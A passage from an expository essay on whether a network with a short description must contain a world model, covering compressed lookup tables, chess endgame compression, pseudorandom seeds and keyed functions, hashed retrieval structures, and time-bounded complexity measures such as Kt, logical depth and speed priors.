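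He also warns that drawing a program as a table doesn't settle how the machine works. We can draw any program that runs for a limited time, even one that reasons, as a tree with a branch for every possible input. His tree for an hour's conversation has around 10^17,500 nodes, but a label for one node takes fewer than 60,000 bits, so a machine could store only the label of its current node and compute the next one. He notes that the circuitry for this would be enormous if the labels were arbitrary. But the labels could instead encode Aunt Bertha's beliefs, and then the machine would be thinking as much as she does.

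### Unpacking as computing

Suppose a program stores the table only in compressed form and unpacks entries as needed. For modular addition, it might store the ten lines above. When someone asks for 5 + 9, it would generate only the weights of unit (5, 9) and run the network with those. To generate them, it has to evaluate (5 + 9) % 113, which is the answer.

This is the best reply to the counterexample. A program that is too short to hold the answers and unpacks them from a rule computes the function by applying that rule, even if we call the program a compressed table. The reply also holds if the program generates all 4.34 million weights for every question and discards them afterwards, because it still does the addition, 12,769 times instead of once.

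A program can unpack the weights once, when it starts, and then keep them in memory. The start-up code adds numbers, but after that the program looks up every answer. Whether such a system "uses the regularity" depends on whether we count the start-up code as part of it. An ordinary neural network is a clearer case, because its full weights sit in memory while it runs. If a researcher later finds a short program that generates those weights, that does not mean the program is inside the network.

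The reply also doesn't apply to every kind of unpacking. Recovering an answer from Harwood's abbreviated entries or from the retrieval structures for names takes some calculation, but the calculation is the same whatever the answers are, so it can't contain the rule behind them.

Where the reply holds, it shows that the program computes the function. Whether the program also contains a world model depends on the rule. The chess generator goes through positions and moves that correspond to those of a real game, so a machine that runs it for every move has a model of chess in the strict sense. A rule like t² for the falling stone includes no such model.

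McDermott gives an example in which compression adds a piece of a model. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. An exhaustive table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and so on, which differ only in the name. Merging them into one set and putting the name in a storage location makes the program much smaller and gives it an internal state that stands for a fact about the judge. McDermott forbids such shortcuts in Block's machine because, with enough of them, it would no longer be a table. According to the argument from shortness, a cap on length should produce shortcuts of this kind.

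### Patterns that are not the rule

There are many ways to shorten a lookup table by exploiting patterns in its answers, without applying the rule itself. Since x + y = y + x, a program for modular addition can put the smaller number first and store answers only for the 6,441 pairs in that order. This halves the table to about 44,000 bits. The program uses this symmetry when it runs, but multiplication modulo 113 is also symmetric, so the same program with different entries would multiply.

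Chess endgame tables offer a large real example. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, compressed the results of all endings with three to five pieces. They wrote each position as a string of bits for the places of the pieces and the side to move, and tried three general methods:

- A decision graph tests the bits one at a time until the result is certain, and merges branches that are identical.
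- A decision diagram does the same but always tests the bits in the same order, so more of its parts turn out identical.
- A pattern list gives a result for each pattern of 0s, 1s and wildcards, where a wildcard matches either bit.

They compared these with a plain file and with Syzygy, the format most chess programs use.

| Method | Size on disk (MiB) | Average lookup time (plain file = 1) |
|---|---|---|
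| Plain file | 113,121 | 1 |
| Decision graph | 1,377 | 1.1 |
| Decision diagram | 786 | 1.2 |
| Pattern list | 637 | 2.8 |
| Syzygy | 378 | 13 |

The savings look better than they are because more than nine tenths of the possible bit strings stand for no position that anyone would look up. For example, two pieces may share a square, or the position may be a rotation of another one in the table. Leaving those out accounts for at least a tenfold saving. The compression programs can also fill such cells with whatever value makes the file smallest.

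The pattern list is many times smaller than a plain list of the remaining positions, and the lookup program uses its patterns on every query. A typical test might check the second bit of the black king's row, which is not a rule of chess. The general methods use chess only to exploit the board's symmetries when preparing the data. They neither move pieces nor encode how pieces move. Even Syzygy's 378 MiB is some three billion bits, while a program that generates the same tables from the rules might need a few tens of thousands of bits. The tables compress well because the lookup programs exploit regularities, but it would be wrong to conclude from file size alone that the programs model the game.

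The decision graph has regularities of both sorts. Gomboc and colleagues compressed the file with a general-purpose compressor before storing it, and it expands from 1,377 MiB on disk to about 3,050 MiB in memory. The lookup program uses the merged branches on every query, but the patterns the compressor found matter only while the file is loading.

Syzygy gets its extra compression partly from the rules of chess. In a position where a capture is possible, the table may hold a false result if that makes the file smaller. The lookup program corrects for this by playing out the captures and looking up the resulting positions, which is a large part of why it is slow. The programmer "syzygy" went further with his tables for suicide chess, a variant in which players must capture when they can. His program also tries the moves that force the opponent to capture, and many of the tables then shrink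 to nothing because every position that still needs an entry is a loss. The program uses a small model of the game in place of some stored answers.

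## Short programs built from a seed or a hash function

The squares and the sums modulo 113 follow rules that anyone can check against the answers. Other strings have equally short descriptions but look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know one number, the seed. Programmers often generate such strings, including the starting weights of most neural networks.

### Output that looks like chance

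A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Cryptographers judge a generator with tests that read a string and either accept or reject it. They call the generator secure if every test that runs in a feasible time accepts its outputs on random seeds as often as it accepts strings of real coin flips, apart from a negligible difference.

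The limit on the test's running time is essential, because a test with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed and check whether any result matched the string. With a 128-bit seed and a million-bit output, the generator has at most 2^128 possible outputs among 2^1,000,000 strings, so this test would accept every output and almost no coin-flip string. But it would have to go through about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is low for the generator's output, which has a program of 128 bits plus the generator's code, and almost certainly high for the coin flips.

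A pseudorandom function gives access to a far longer output, one piece at a time. It uses a secret key to turn each input into a value that looks like a fresh random string. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), showed how to build one whose values no efficient test can distinguish from those of a truly random function, even if the test chooses the inputs. An early version of the paper, from 1983, compares the function to a pad of coin flips that one can open at any page. With a 128-bit key and 128-bit inputs and outputs, the pad would hold about 4 × 10^40 bits.

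The construction uses a generator that turns 128 bits into 256. Each digit of the input determines which half of the generator's output to keep, 0 for the left and 1 for the right. For the input 010, the program applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half, applies it to that half and keeps the right half, then applies it once more and keeps the left half, which is the value. An input of 128 digits takes 128 steps. The possible values form the leaves of a tree with 2^128 leaves, and the program computes the one it needs without storing any of them.

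All this assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, exist. Bogdanov and Rosen state in their tutorial *Pseudorandom Functions* that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. In practice, people use keyed hash functions and ciphers that have withstood years of attack.

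### An untrained network

Before training starts, engineers usually fill a network with random numbers from a generator. These two lines of Python produce a million weights of 16 bits each:

```
from numpy.random import default_rng
w = default_rng(0).normal(size=10**6).astype("float16")
```

The weights take up 16 million bits. The two lines of code that generate them have about 90 characters, or 740 bits, and the 0 in brackets is the seed. The code for NumPy's generator also counts, but the total is still a tiny fraction of 16 million bits. The network's own code adds little, so the whole function has a short description.

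A short program can generate a network's weights from a seed or a hash function without using any data. The network then multiplies its inputs by arbitrary numbers, and nothing inside it corresponds to anything in the world, except by accident. This is the simplest counterexample to the claim that short weights imply a model inside the network.

A short description is no evidence of a model unless the network is also right about something. One can fairly object that nobody ever claimed that short weights imply a model in networks that give wrong answers. Altair's filter, for instance, requires good performance as well as a short description, and an untrained network would fail the performance requirement. Seeds also affect how one should read a measured size, because random numbers from a known seed take almost no space to describe. Some methods for compressing trained networks exploit this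 by expressing what training changed through a random projection.

### Lucky seeds

A program can also be right by luck. For example, a program with no information about primes can guess whether each of 20 large numbers is prime by joining a seed to the number, hashing the result, and using one bit of the hash as its yes or no. A given seed gets all 20 answers right with a probability of 1 in 2^20, so finding one that does by trying seeds in turn takes about a million tries on average, which a laptop can do in seconds. The resulting program is short and gets all 20 answers right, but it has only a 50% chance of being right on a new number.

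A seed found after a million tries takes about 20 bits to write down, as many as the 20 answers take. The seed is therefore a way of storing the answers, although no bit of it corresponds to any one question.

The earlier count of programs applies to seeds of any size. Each of the 2^k seeds of k bits produces one list of answers, so the seeds can match at most a fraction

2^k / 2^n = 2^(k−n)

of the 2^n possible lists of n yes/no answers. If k and n are both 20, the limit is 1, though a good hash function reaches only about 63% of the lists because some seeds give the same list. For a 64-bit seed and 1,000 arbitrary answers, the fraction is 2^(−936), or about one in 10^282. A longer search doesn't help, because the right seed almost certainly doesn't exist. Choosing among many hash functions doesn't help much either, since the program then has to include the choice, and that takes bits too.

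A seed can also beat chance without getting every answer right. If we could try all 2^64 seeds on 1,000 arbitrary answers, the best one would get about 640 right, compared with the 500 we expect from guessing. That search would take almost 600 years at a billion seeds a second, but even the best of a million seeds gets about 575. A score a little above chance is therefore weak evidence if somebody picked the program out of many for its score. A score of 900 is stronger evidence, because getting that many arbitrary answers right takes a program of roughly 530 bits.

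There is also a guarantee about new questions. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, prove a standard result that makes Occam's razor precise. Suppose we fix in advance a set of programs, each of which we can specify in ℓ bits, and draw m examples at random. Call a program bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad program gets a single example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m with probability at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^ℓ programs, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most

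2^ℓ · e^(−εm).

This is below δ as soon as

m ≥ (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a 64-bit seed, an error rate of 1% and a risk δ of one in a thousand, the number of random examples needed, m, is about 5,100. A seed that gets all of them right is almost certainly right on at least 99% of new examples from the same source. For a million 16-bit weights, the same calculation gives about 1.1 billion examples.

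Seeds therefore refute the claim that a short program must contain a model. They don't refute the weaker claim that a short program has found a regularity in the answers if it gets far more of them right than it has bits. The Occam result also supports some trust in the program on new inputs, if they come from the same source as the tested ones. That result holds however the program works, so it doesn't show whether the program contains a model.

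### Tables with a hashed index

The retrieval structures for names never fail visibly on inputs they don't contain, although Harwood had assumed that a table would. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neater way to build such a structure as background to its own method.

1. Reserve 1,024 bits of memory, with values still to be decided.
2. Let a hash function assign to each input a random-looking subset of these bits. The program's answer is yes if the subset contains an odd number of 1s.
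3. For each of the 1,024 inputs whose answers we want to store, write an equation which requires the subset to give the right answer. This makes 1,024 equations in 1,024 unknown bits, and ordinary elimination solves them.

The equations have about a 29% chance of being solvable for every possible set of answers. If they have no solution, one tries another hash function, and a few attempts are enough. Real versions draw each subset from a short stretch of neighbouring bits to make lookups fast.

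The structure uses one bit per stored answer, plus a little code. According to *Static Retrieval Revisited*, known constructions for yes/no answers exceed this minimum by only about log n bits for n answers while keeping lookups fast, assuming perfect hash functions. The counting bound is therefore nearly exact. A program needs only slightly more than one bit per answer to store any set of answers, and must exploit a regularity in them to use less than one.

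Every string has a subset, so the program answers every input. On inputs that nobody stored, it is right only half the time, as if by coin flip. A tester who knows the right answers will notice this, but one who doesn't will see the program respond to every input in the same way, with no error message.

Hermann and colleagues also built a hybrid of table and model. Their example is a set of web addresses, each labeled good, AI slop or phishing. A hashed table needs log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per address, however long the addresses are. If 95% are good, 4% slop and 1% phishing, shorter codes for the common labels bring this down to about 0.32 bits. The hybrid adds a small machine-learning model that estimates the probability of each label from the address. Storing a label then takes about log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. This is 0.07 bits when p is 0.95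 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. The aim is to minimize the total number of bits for the labels plus the size of the model.

On a real collection of addresses labelled phishing or good, in roughly equal numbers, the hybrid needed 0.053 bits per address. Any structure that ignored the content of the addresses would have needed at least 0.99. The counting argument implies that labels stored in so few bits must be regular, and addresses with sneaky misspellings, for instance, are more likely to be phishing. Yet part of the structure is a table that corrects the model's mistakes on particular addresses. The model also doesn't have to work beyond the collection, and Hermann and colleagues remark that overfitting is desirable here to some extent. For an address outside the collection, the model's probabilities still determine how the program reads the stray bits it finds in the table, so the answer should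 tend towards labels with high probability under the model, which would make a mistake harder to spot than if the answer were random.

### An environment with a secret key

Suppose the environment itself is a keyed hash. In each round it shows a 128-bit number x and gives a reward if the reply equals the first bit of F(s, x), where F is a pseudorandom function and s is a fixed 128-bit key. A program that contains F and s answers correctly every time. It has the same key as the environment and follows the same procedure, so it is an exact world model in the strict sense.

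Alan Turing described something similar in 1950, in a passage that Bogdanov and Rosen use as an epigraph. He had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they hadn't tried.

In principle, some 150 answers are likely enough to identify the key, because each one-bit answer rules out about half of the wrong keys. But finding it means searching 2^128 keys, which would take about ten trillion years at 10^18 keys a second. Bogdanov and Rosen give a short proof that no efficient learner can avoid this difficulty. Suppose an efficient learner could predict new answers from old ones. We could give it answers from an unknown source, have it predict the next one, and check the prediction. It would often be right if the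 source was the keyed function, and right half the time if the source was coin flips. This would give us an efficient test that distinguishes the function from coin flips, and a secure function allows no such test.

Training by small adjustments to weights is an efficient learner in this sense, so it would not find the key from examples. At best, the network would store the answers it had seen and guess the rest. A programmer who has the key can write a short world model of this environment, but no feasible amount of training on questions and answers will produce it.

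Suppose a tester sees a box with a 5,000-bit program answer 100,000 questions correctly, and every feasible statistical test finds that the answers look like coin flips. The counting argument still shows that the answers have a regularity. In this case the program's length is better evidence of that regularity than anything the tester could extract from the answers. But the length alone doesn't show that the box computes the hash for each question, since it could have used the key to unpack a table of answers when it was switched on.

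The key has to belong to a secure function, because a network can find the rule behind an ordinary generator, which is fast but not designed to resist attack. In *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, Hassan (2021) trained a network to predict the output of the common generator xorshift128 from its earlier outputs, without the seed, and reached 100% accuracy. *Forecasting Pseudo Random Numbers Using Deep Learning* (2021) reports a good approximation for a variant of the linear congruential generator, another old type. A network that perfectly predicts an environment driven by one of these generators has learned its dynamics in some form, even though the environment looks random to a casual observer.

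### When a compressor finds nothing

To apply the argument from shortness to a real network, people measure its description length by compressing the weights. The compressed length is an upper bound on K, the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights. A small result therefore proves that a short description exists, but a large one may only mean that the compressor failed to detect a pattern.

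The million untrained weights show how much larger a compressed file can be than a program that generates the same data. The weights follow a bell curve, so a coder designed for bell curves would save two or three bits per weight, leaving between 13 and 14 million bits that look like noise. Two lines of code and a generator can reproduce all the weights.

If secure generators exist, every efficient compressor fails on almost all of their outputs, so better compressors would not close this gap. Suppose an efficient compressor could shrink these outputs, which all have short and fast programs. We could then test a string of unknown origin by checking whether it shrinks by 20 bits or more. Coin flips would pass less than once in a million times, because there are too few short files. The generator's outputs would pass every time, so the test would tell them apart from coin flips and the generator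 would not be secure. Goldberg and colleagues state a related result, that if secure one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can decide in general whether a given string can be printed by a program within a given length and time limit.

A trained network could in principle hide a short description in the same way. Nobody has a reason to expect a secure cipher in the weights, but a less exotic description often does exist. A training run is a deterministic program if the computer rounds its arithmetic the same way every time. Its inputs are the training data, the training code and a seed, and its output is the finished weights, so

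K(w) ≤ K(data) + K(training code) + |seed| + c.

This bound is of little use for a large language model, because the training text is usually far bigger than the weights. For the small networks that researchers train on addition modulo 113, one line of code generates the data. The bound is perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits, even if the weights look messy and a compressor can barely shrink them.

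That holds whether a network has memorised its sums or found a general method. A single training run can even produce both kinds of network, because some networks memorise first and change to a general method later. The descriptions of the two sets of weights then differ only in the training step at which to stop, which takes perhaps 20 bits to specify. Generating the weights from such a description takes as long as the training did.

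## Short programs that are slow, and measures that count running time

A network described by a short program has two relevant running times. Rebuilding time is how long the program takes to print the full weights, and answering time is how long the network takes to turn one input into an output. Both are short for the table network. Its ten lines of code rebuild the 4.34 million weights in about a second, and the network answers in a single pass. But either time can be very long while the other is very short. A training run can take days to produce a network that answers in milliseconds, and a chess program that searches the whole game loads immediately but would never finish its first move.

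Kolmogorov complexity ignores both times. Some of the short descriptions in the counterexamples are very slow to run, so a natural fix is to count running time as well as length.

### Two checkpoints of one training run

A training run is one of these slow descriptions, since its code, data and seed determine the finished weights. Suppose engineers train a small network on 3,831 of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and hold back the rest for testing. The network has 200,000 weights of 16 bits, or 3.2 million bits. After 1,000 steps it has memorised its examples but gets most of the held-back sums wrong. After 40,000 steps, when the run ends, it has learned a general method and gets nearly all of them right. The engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at both points.

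The same program can print either checkpoint if we change only the step at which it stops. Any number up to 40,000 fits into 16 bits, so the lengths of the two descriptions differ by at most about 16 bits. The true values of K may be further apart, because one checkpoint could have a much shorter description that doesn't involve training. But both are at most perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits, around a hundredth of the plain size of the weights.

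The ceiling is this low because the training data are regular. One line of the program computes (x + y) % 113 to generate the examples, so even the description of the memorising checkpoint contains the rule for modular addition, although that network gets most new sums wrong. If the engineers had used arbitrary answers, the network would still have memorised them, but the program would have had to list them, which takes another 3,831 × 6.82 ≈ 26,000 bits.

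One could object that a training run is a strange way to describe a network, since nobody distributes a network by sending the code and asking the recipient to repeat the training. This objection amounts to a limit on rebuilding time. Each training step takes about 5 billion arithmetic operations, because every weight is used in a multiplication and an addition for each example, and computing the corrections takes about twice as many operations as that. The run therefore takes about 5 × 10^12 operations to reach the early checkpoint and 2 × 10^14 to reach the late one, while a program that unpacks the weights from a compressed file needs perhaps a hundred million.

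A limit of ten billion steps would rule out the training run as a description of either checkpoint, but it wouldn't show which checkpoint has learned the rule. That would depend on whether only one of them has another short, fast program that prints it, and the table network shows that even a pure lookup table can have such a program.

### Searching moves and searching programs

A chess program that searches exhaustively is short but very slow. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^120 possible games, so a machine that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^102 seconds to choose its first move. Like the generator of the chess dictionary, the program has a world model in the strict sense.

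A short, slow program can also get the right answer without a model of anything in particular, by running every possible program and testing the outputs. Since some programs never stop, it can't run each to the end before starting the next. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a schedule that avoids this problem, called FAST, which is a modified form of a search method by Leonid Levin. In phase i, FAST runs every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i − l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. A program of l bits that needs T steps finishes in about phase l + log2 T, and by then the schedule has used roughly 2 × 2^l × T steps.

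FAST only lists outputs, whereas Levin's search also tests them. To predict the falling stone, the search could test whether an output begins with 1, 4, 9, 16, then print the number that follows. The search code is short and doesn't mention stones or speeds. The candidate that passes might be the multiplier, the simulator, or a program that matches the first four numbers by accident and continues differently. If it is the simulator, a world model exists briefly in the computer's memory, and the computer has to find it again for the next question. Someone who read only the search code, as one reads a network's weights, would not find the simulator there.

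Given enough observations and enough time, this one program can predict any sequence that follows a computable rule. Its success shows that the observations contain a regularity, but nothing about what was in the program beforehand.

An ordinary network can't work in either of these ways. Its code fixes the number of operations in one pass through its layers, whatever the values of the weights. The small network above takes about 400,000. If such a network played chess well, it would do so without examining 10^120 lines of play. Its design therefore already limits answering time, although a network gets more steps if it runs repeatedly on its own output, as a language model does when it writes a long text. Rebuilding time has no such limit, because a researcher looking for a short description can choose any program.

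### Four measures with a clock

The simplest way to count time is to set a deadline. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is

K^t(x) = the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps.

Only programs that print x within t steps count towards K^t(x), and their running time within that limit makes no difference. As t grows, K^t(x) falls towards K(x). If t is large enough to copy out x, K^t(x) is never much more than the length of x, because a program can contain x and print it.

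Levin complexity has no deadline and adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log2 t over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the length of p in bits and t is its running time.

In Kt, each doubling of the running time adds one bit. The logarithm matches the time needed to search through programs. Schmidhuber reports, following Levin, that FAST prints every string x with Kt(x) ≤ k within about 2^(k+1) steps. A program that finds x by this search therefore gets about Kt(x) + 1 bits for its running time, plus its own length, so its total is never lower than that of the best description of x.

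Plain K has no such safeguard. Charles Bennett devised a program that shows the difference, which *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) calls his diagonal algorithm. Roughly, given n and T, it runs all programs shorter than n bits for T steps each and prints the first n-bit string that none of them printed. There are fewer than 2^n such programs, so at least one string is left over. Take n = 100,000 and T = 2^40. The program is perhaps a few thousand bits long, so K of its output is small, but by construction K^T of the output is at least 100,000. The search takes about 2^100,040 steps, which Kt counts as about 100,040 bits. Printing the string literally gives a slightly lower total, 100,000 bits plus about 17 for the time, so Kt of the string is about what it would be if the string had no short description.

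Bennett used this algorithm to illustrate his own measure, logical depth, which is a running time instead of a length. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes the versions he considered. He began with the running time of the shortest program for x, then allowed programs up to s bits longer than the shortest, and finally turned to programs that are themselves nearly impossible to compress. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, write this last version as

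depth_b(x) = the least d such that some program p with |p| ≤ K(p) + b prints x within d steps.

The condition on p means that no description of p is more than b bits shorter than p. It excludes the program that contains a long, regular string and prints it, because that program has a much shorter description.

Antunes and colleagues also construct a series of ever longer strings for which raising the allowance b by one bit reduces the depth from a function that grows faster than any computable function to a computable one. The running time of the shortest program can therefore be misleading, since a program only one bit longer may be vastly faster.

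Bennett calls a string deep if every nearly incompressible program for it takes a long time to run, and shallow otherwise. A string of coin flips is shallow because no program for it is much shorter than a fast one that contains the string and copies it out. A million repetitions of "01" are also shallow, because the short loop that prints them is fast. Under the slow growth law, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains it, a deterministic program is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one quickly.

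Schmidhuber's speed prior turns the cost of time into probabilities. A prior assigns probabilities to strings before anyone has seen data. The best-known general one, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives x the probability that a universal computer prints something beginning with x when it reads coin flips as its program. That prior takes no account of running time, and nobody can compute it. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber postulates instead that all the strings that take longer than t steps to compute should together have a probability inversely proportional to t. He gives a way to draw strings from the resulting prior:

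1. Toss a coin until it shows heads. If this takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run the universal computer within this budget, and toss the coin for a new program bit whenever the computer asks for one.
3. Each time it asks, halve the budget.

The speed prior S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. It is at most 2^(−Kt(x)), so strings with a high Levin complexity are improbable. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, S(x) is the sum of

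2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

over all programs p that print a string beginning with x, where t(p, x) is the time p takes to do so. They propose a variant with 2^(−|p|) in place of 2^(−2|p|), so that each program's weight is exactly 2 to the minus its cost in Kt. In Schmidhuber's version, a bit of program length costs as much as two doublings of the running time.

Both priors favor fast programs in the long run. If one program prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, the combined share of programs slower by an ever-growing factor shrinks to zero as n grows. Filan and colleagues also prove that a predictor using their prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any deterministic sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. Like the Occam result for seeds, this guarantee is about predictions and holds whatever steps the winning programs take.

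### Tables, seeds and slow programs under each measure

The table below applies the measures to the examples so far. The figures are rough and count one arithmetic operation as one step. The third column shows whether the short description still counts under a limit of ten billion steps.

| What the program prints | Length of the short program | Rebuilding within 10^10 steps? | Time charge in Kt |
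|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the table network (69 million bits) | 1,700 bits | yes | about 27 bits |
| A million random weights from a seed (16 million bits) | 740 bits plus the generator | yes | about 27 bits |
| The memorising checkpoint (3.2 million bits) | a few tens of thousands of bits | no | about 42 bits |
| The checkpoint with the general method (3.2 million bits) | a few tens of thousands of bits | no | about 47 bits |
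| The perfect chess dictionary (10^43 entries) | a few tens of thousands of bits | no | at least 143 bits |
| Bennett's string (100,000 bits) | a few thousand bits | no | about 100,040 bits |

A limit on running time excludes only slow descriptions. The table network and the seeded weights both pass, because their generators do little more than write out the numbers. Neither contains a world model, so under any limit that allows enough time to print the weights, short weights still don't imply a model inside the network.

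Kt removes even less. Its time term is tiny compared with the lengths of these programs, except in the case of Bennett's string. A training run of 2 × 10^14 operations adds only 47 bits to a description of tens of thousands of bits. One of the two checkpoints is 40 times as far into the run as the other, but their time terms differ by only about 5 bits. Even the chess dictionary has a low Kt. Its 10^43 entries would take an impossibly long time to print, but the logarithm reduces that time to fewer bits than a line of text.

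A fixed limit also rules out the dictionary for its length alone, since no program can print 10^43 entries in ten billion steps. If the limit grows with the length of the output, the dictionary may pass. A program that works backward from the final positions processes each position and its moves a limited number of times, so it takes modest time per entry, even though finding a single perfect move from scratch is hopeless.

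Logical depth sorts the examples differently. The table network's weights and the seeded weights are shallow, while Bennett's string is deep, although it describes nothing in the world. The list of distances for the falling stone is shallow even when the simulator prints it, although the simulator is the only one of the three programs with a world model. Depth could even rank the checkpoints in the wrong order, because the later one might be shallower if training arrived at weights close to the formulas of the periodic network. Real trained weights contain leftovers from the random start, and nobody can read off their depth to check.

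A strict limit on answering time can exclude the programs that the inference is meant to find. To give the stone's distance after 999 seconds, the simulator performs 1,998 additions, the multiplier performs one multiplication, and the table reads one entry. A limit of 100 steps per answer would remove the simulator and keep the other two. This fits the guess by Hubinger and colleagues that a penalty on running time would work against search.

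The stone is a special case because its motion has a formula that skips the intermediate seconds. For some systems, no method is faster than computing each step in order, a property that the 2011 paper on unpredictability calls computational irreducibility. A fast program for such a system has to simulate the steps or store answers in advance, and a strict limit on answering time would leave only the stored answers.

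### The price of a step

Between a deadline and a logarithm, one could charge for time in many other ways, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose that a program of 1,000 bits answers a set of questions in 2^20 steps each, which is about a million, and that a lookup table of 1,000,000 bits answers them in 32 steps. The cost in Kt is

- 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 bits for the program, and
- 1,000,000 + 5 = 1,000,005 bits for the table.

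The program wins by a factor of almost a thousand. If each step costs one bit instead, the totals are

- 1,000 + 1,048,576 = 1,049,576 bits for the program, and
- 1,000,000 + 32 = 1,000,032 bits for the table.

Now the table wins, as it does whenever the charge per step is above 999,000 / 1,048,544, or about 0.95 bits. With a logarithmic charge, the table would win only if each doubling of the time added more than 999,000 / 15 = 66,600 bits. If we instead use K^t, with t as the limit on time per answer, the program wins when t is at least 2^20, and the table wins when t is at least 32 but less than 2^20.

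The right weight for running time relative to program length depends on what the measure is for, and no theorem settles it. Someone who pays for memory and electricity could work out an exchange rate, but it would vary with the number of questions, because the table is stored once while the million steps are repeated for every question. The logarithm in Kt is a natural weight for the problem of finding a program by search, but that is not obviously a reason to use it for deciding what a network does.

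A large penalty per step also works against the original purpose of excluding lookup tables, because it lets a table beat a short but slow program. A larger domain can offset this. If the number of questions doubles, the table grows to 2,000,000 bits, and a program that still needs 2^20 steps per answer beats it even at one bit per step. If the program's running time doubles too, the larger domain doesn't help.

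Engineers limit both the length of a network's description and its running time when they choose the number of weights and layers before training. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, connect these limits to time-bounded complexity for transformers, the design behind most language models. They define a version of K that counts only programs that run within given limits on steps and memory. They then show how to set a transformer's weights so that it interprets any such program, given as a sequence of trainable symbols before the input. The number of layers grows in proportion to the step limit, and the length of input the network can handle grows in proportion to the memory limit.

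Shaw and colleagues measure the weights by the length of the program they encode. As in K^t, running time doesn't add to this measure, but the program must finish within a limit. An objective of this type adds the length of the program to the length of the code needed to correct the remaining errors. As the limits grow, it comes within a constant of the best possible compression of any data set. The constant may not be small for a real network and a real data set, and Shaw and colleagues point out that imitating a general-purpose computer step by step wastes much of what a transformer can do.

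They also tested a practical version of the objective on a task with a simple algorithm. It gave a good score to a compact solution they had built by hand, which worked well on new inputs, but standard training methods starting from random weights did not find one like it. A measure can therefore rank a short, general program first while ordinary training reaches a different solution, so one still has to examine a trained network to find out what it has learned.

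### How hard these measures are to compute

Unlike K, K^t and Kt are computable in principle. One can find K^t(x) by running every program no longer than x for t steps and keeping the shortest one that prints x. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit, so this is impractical once the shortest program is longer than about 60 bits. Levin's search has the same problem with Kt. The table network's weights have a Kt of at most about 1,700 bits in a suitable language, and a search that needs 2^1,700 steps will never find the ten lines of code.

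A proposed description can be checked by running it for t steps and comparing the output with x, so deciding whether K^t(x) is at most s is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers can be verified quickly with the right hint. If secure one-way functions exist, the problem is infeasible. However, Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody has shown it to be among the hardest problems in NP, so it is still unknown whether a fast method for it would give fast methods for all of NP.

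Liu and Pass (2020) showed in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that cryptographic one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This holds for any polynomial time limit t(n) at least slightly larger than the string length n. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings for all large enough n.

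The hardness of K^t can be used to build a one-way function. The function takes a number l and a long string, runs the first l bits of the string as a program for t steps, and returns l together with the output. This is easy to compute. Inverting it means finding an l-bit program that prints a given string within t steps. Anyone who could do that reliably could compute K^t(x) by trying l = 1, 2, 3 and so on for a string x, since the first l that succeeds is K^t(x). So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert at least some of the time, and a standard method turns such a weakly one-way function into a strong one.

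For the other direction, a method that always computed K^t would break a pseudorandom generator, just as a compressor that shrank the generator's outputs would. But a method that errs on a small fraction of strings might err on exactly those outputs, which are very rare among all strings. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that lengthens its seed by only O(log n) bits and loses almost none of the seed's randomness, so its outputs are too numerous for the errors to cover them all.

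Estimating K^t is hard only for a small minority of strings. For a random string of n bits, one can estimate K^t as n. For strings of a million bits, this is within about 20 bits of the truth in all but roughly one case in a million, because so few strings compress by more than that. Liu and Pass show that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can do much better than always answering n, even if its estimate only has to be within a multiple of log n of the right value.

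The obvious method for deciding whether Kt(x) is at most s takes exponential time, but nobody has proved that a polynomial-time method is impossible. Goldberg and colleagues do describe a proof for a randomised version of Kt, in which the program may toss coins and must print x with a probability of at least two thirds. No efficient algorithm can compute this version, even if the algorithm also tosses coins, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about cryptography.

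The speed priors are also hard to compute. Filan and colleagues show that neither Schmidhuber's prior nor their own can be computed in polynomial time, and that Schmidhuber's takes at most exponential time and theirs at most doubly exponential time. Logical depth is not computable. *Feasible Depth* proposes two restricted versions of it, one for machines with a fixed number of states and one for programs that run in polynomial time. Both keep the slow growth law and count trivial and random sequences as shallow.

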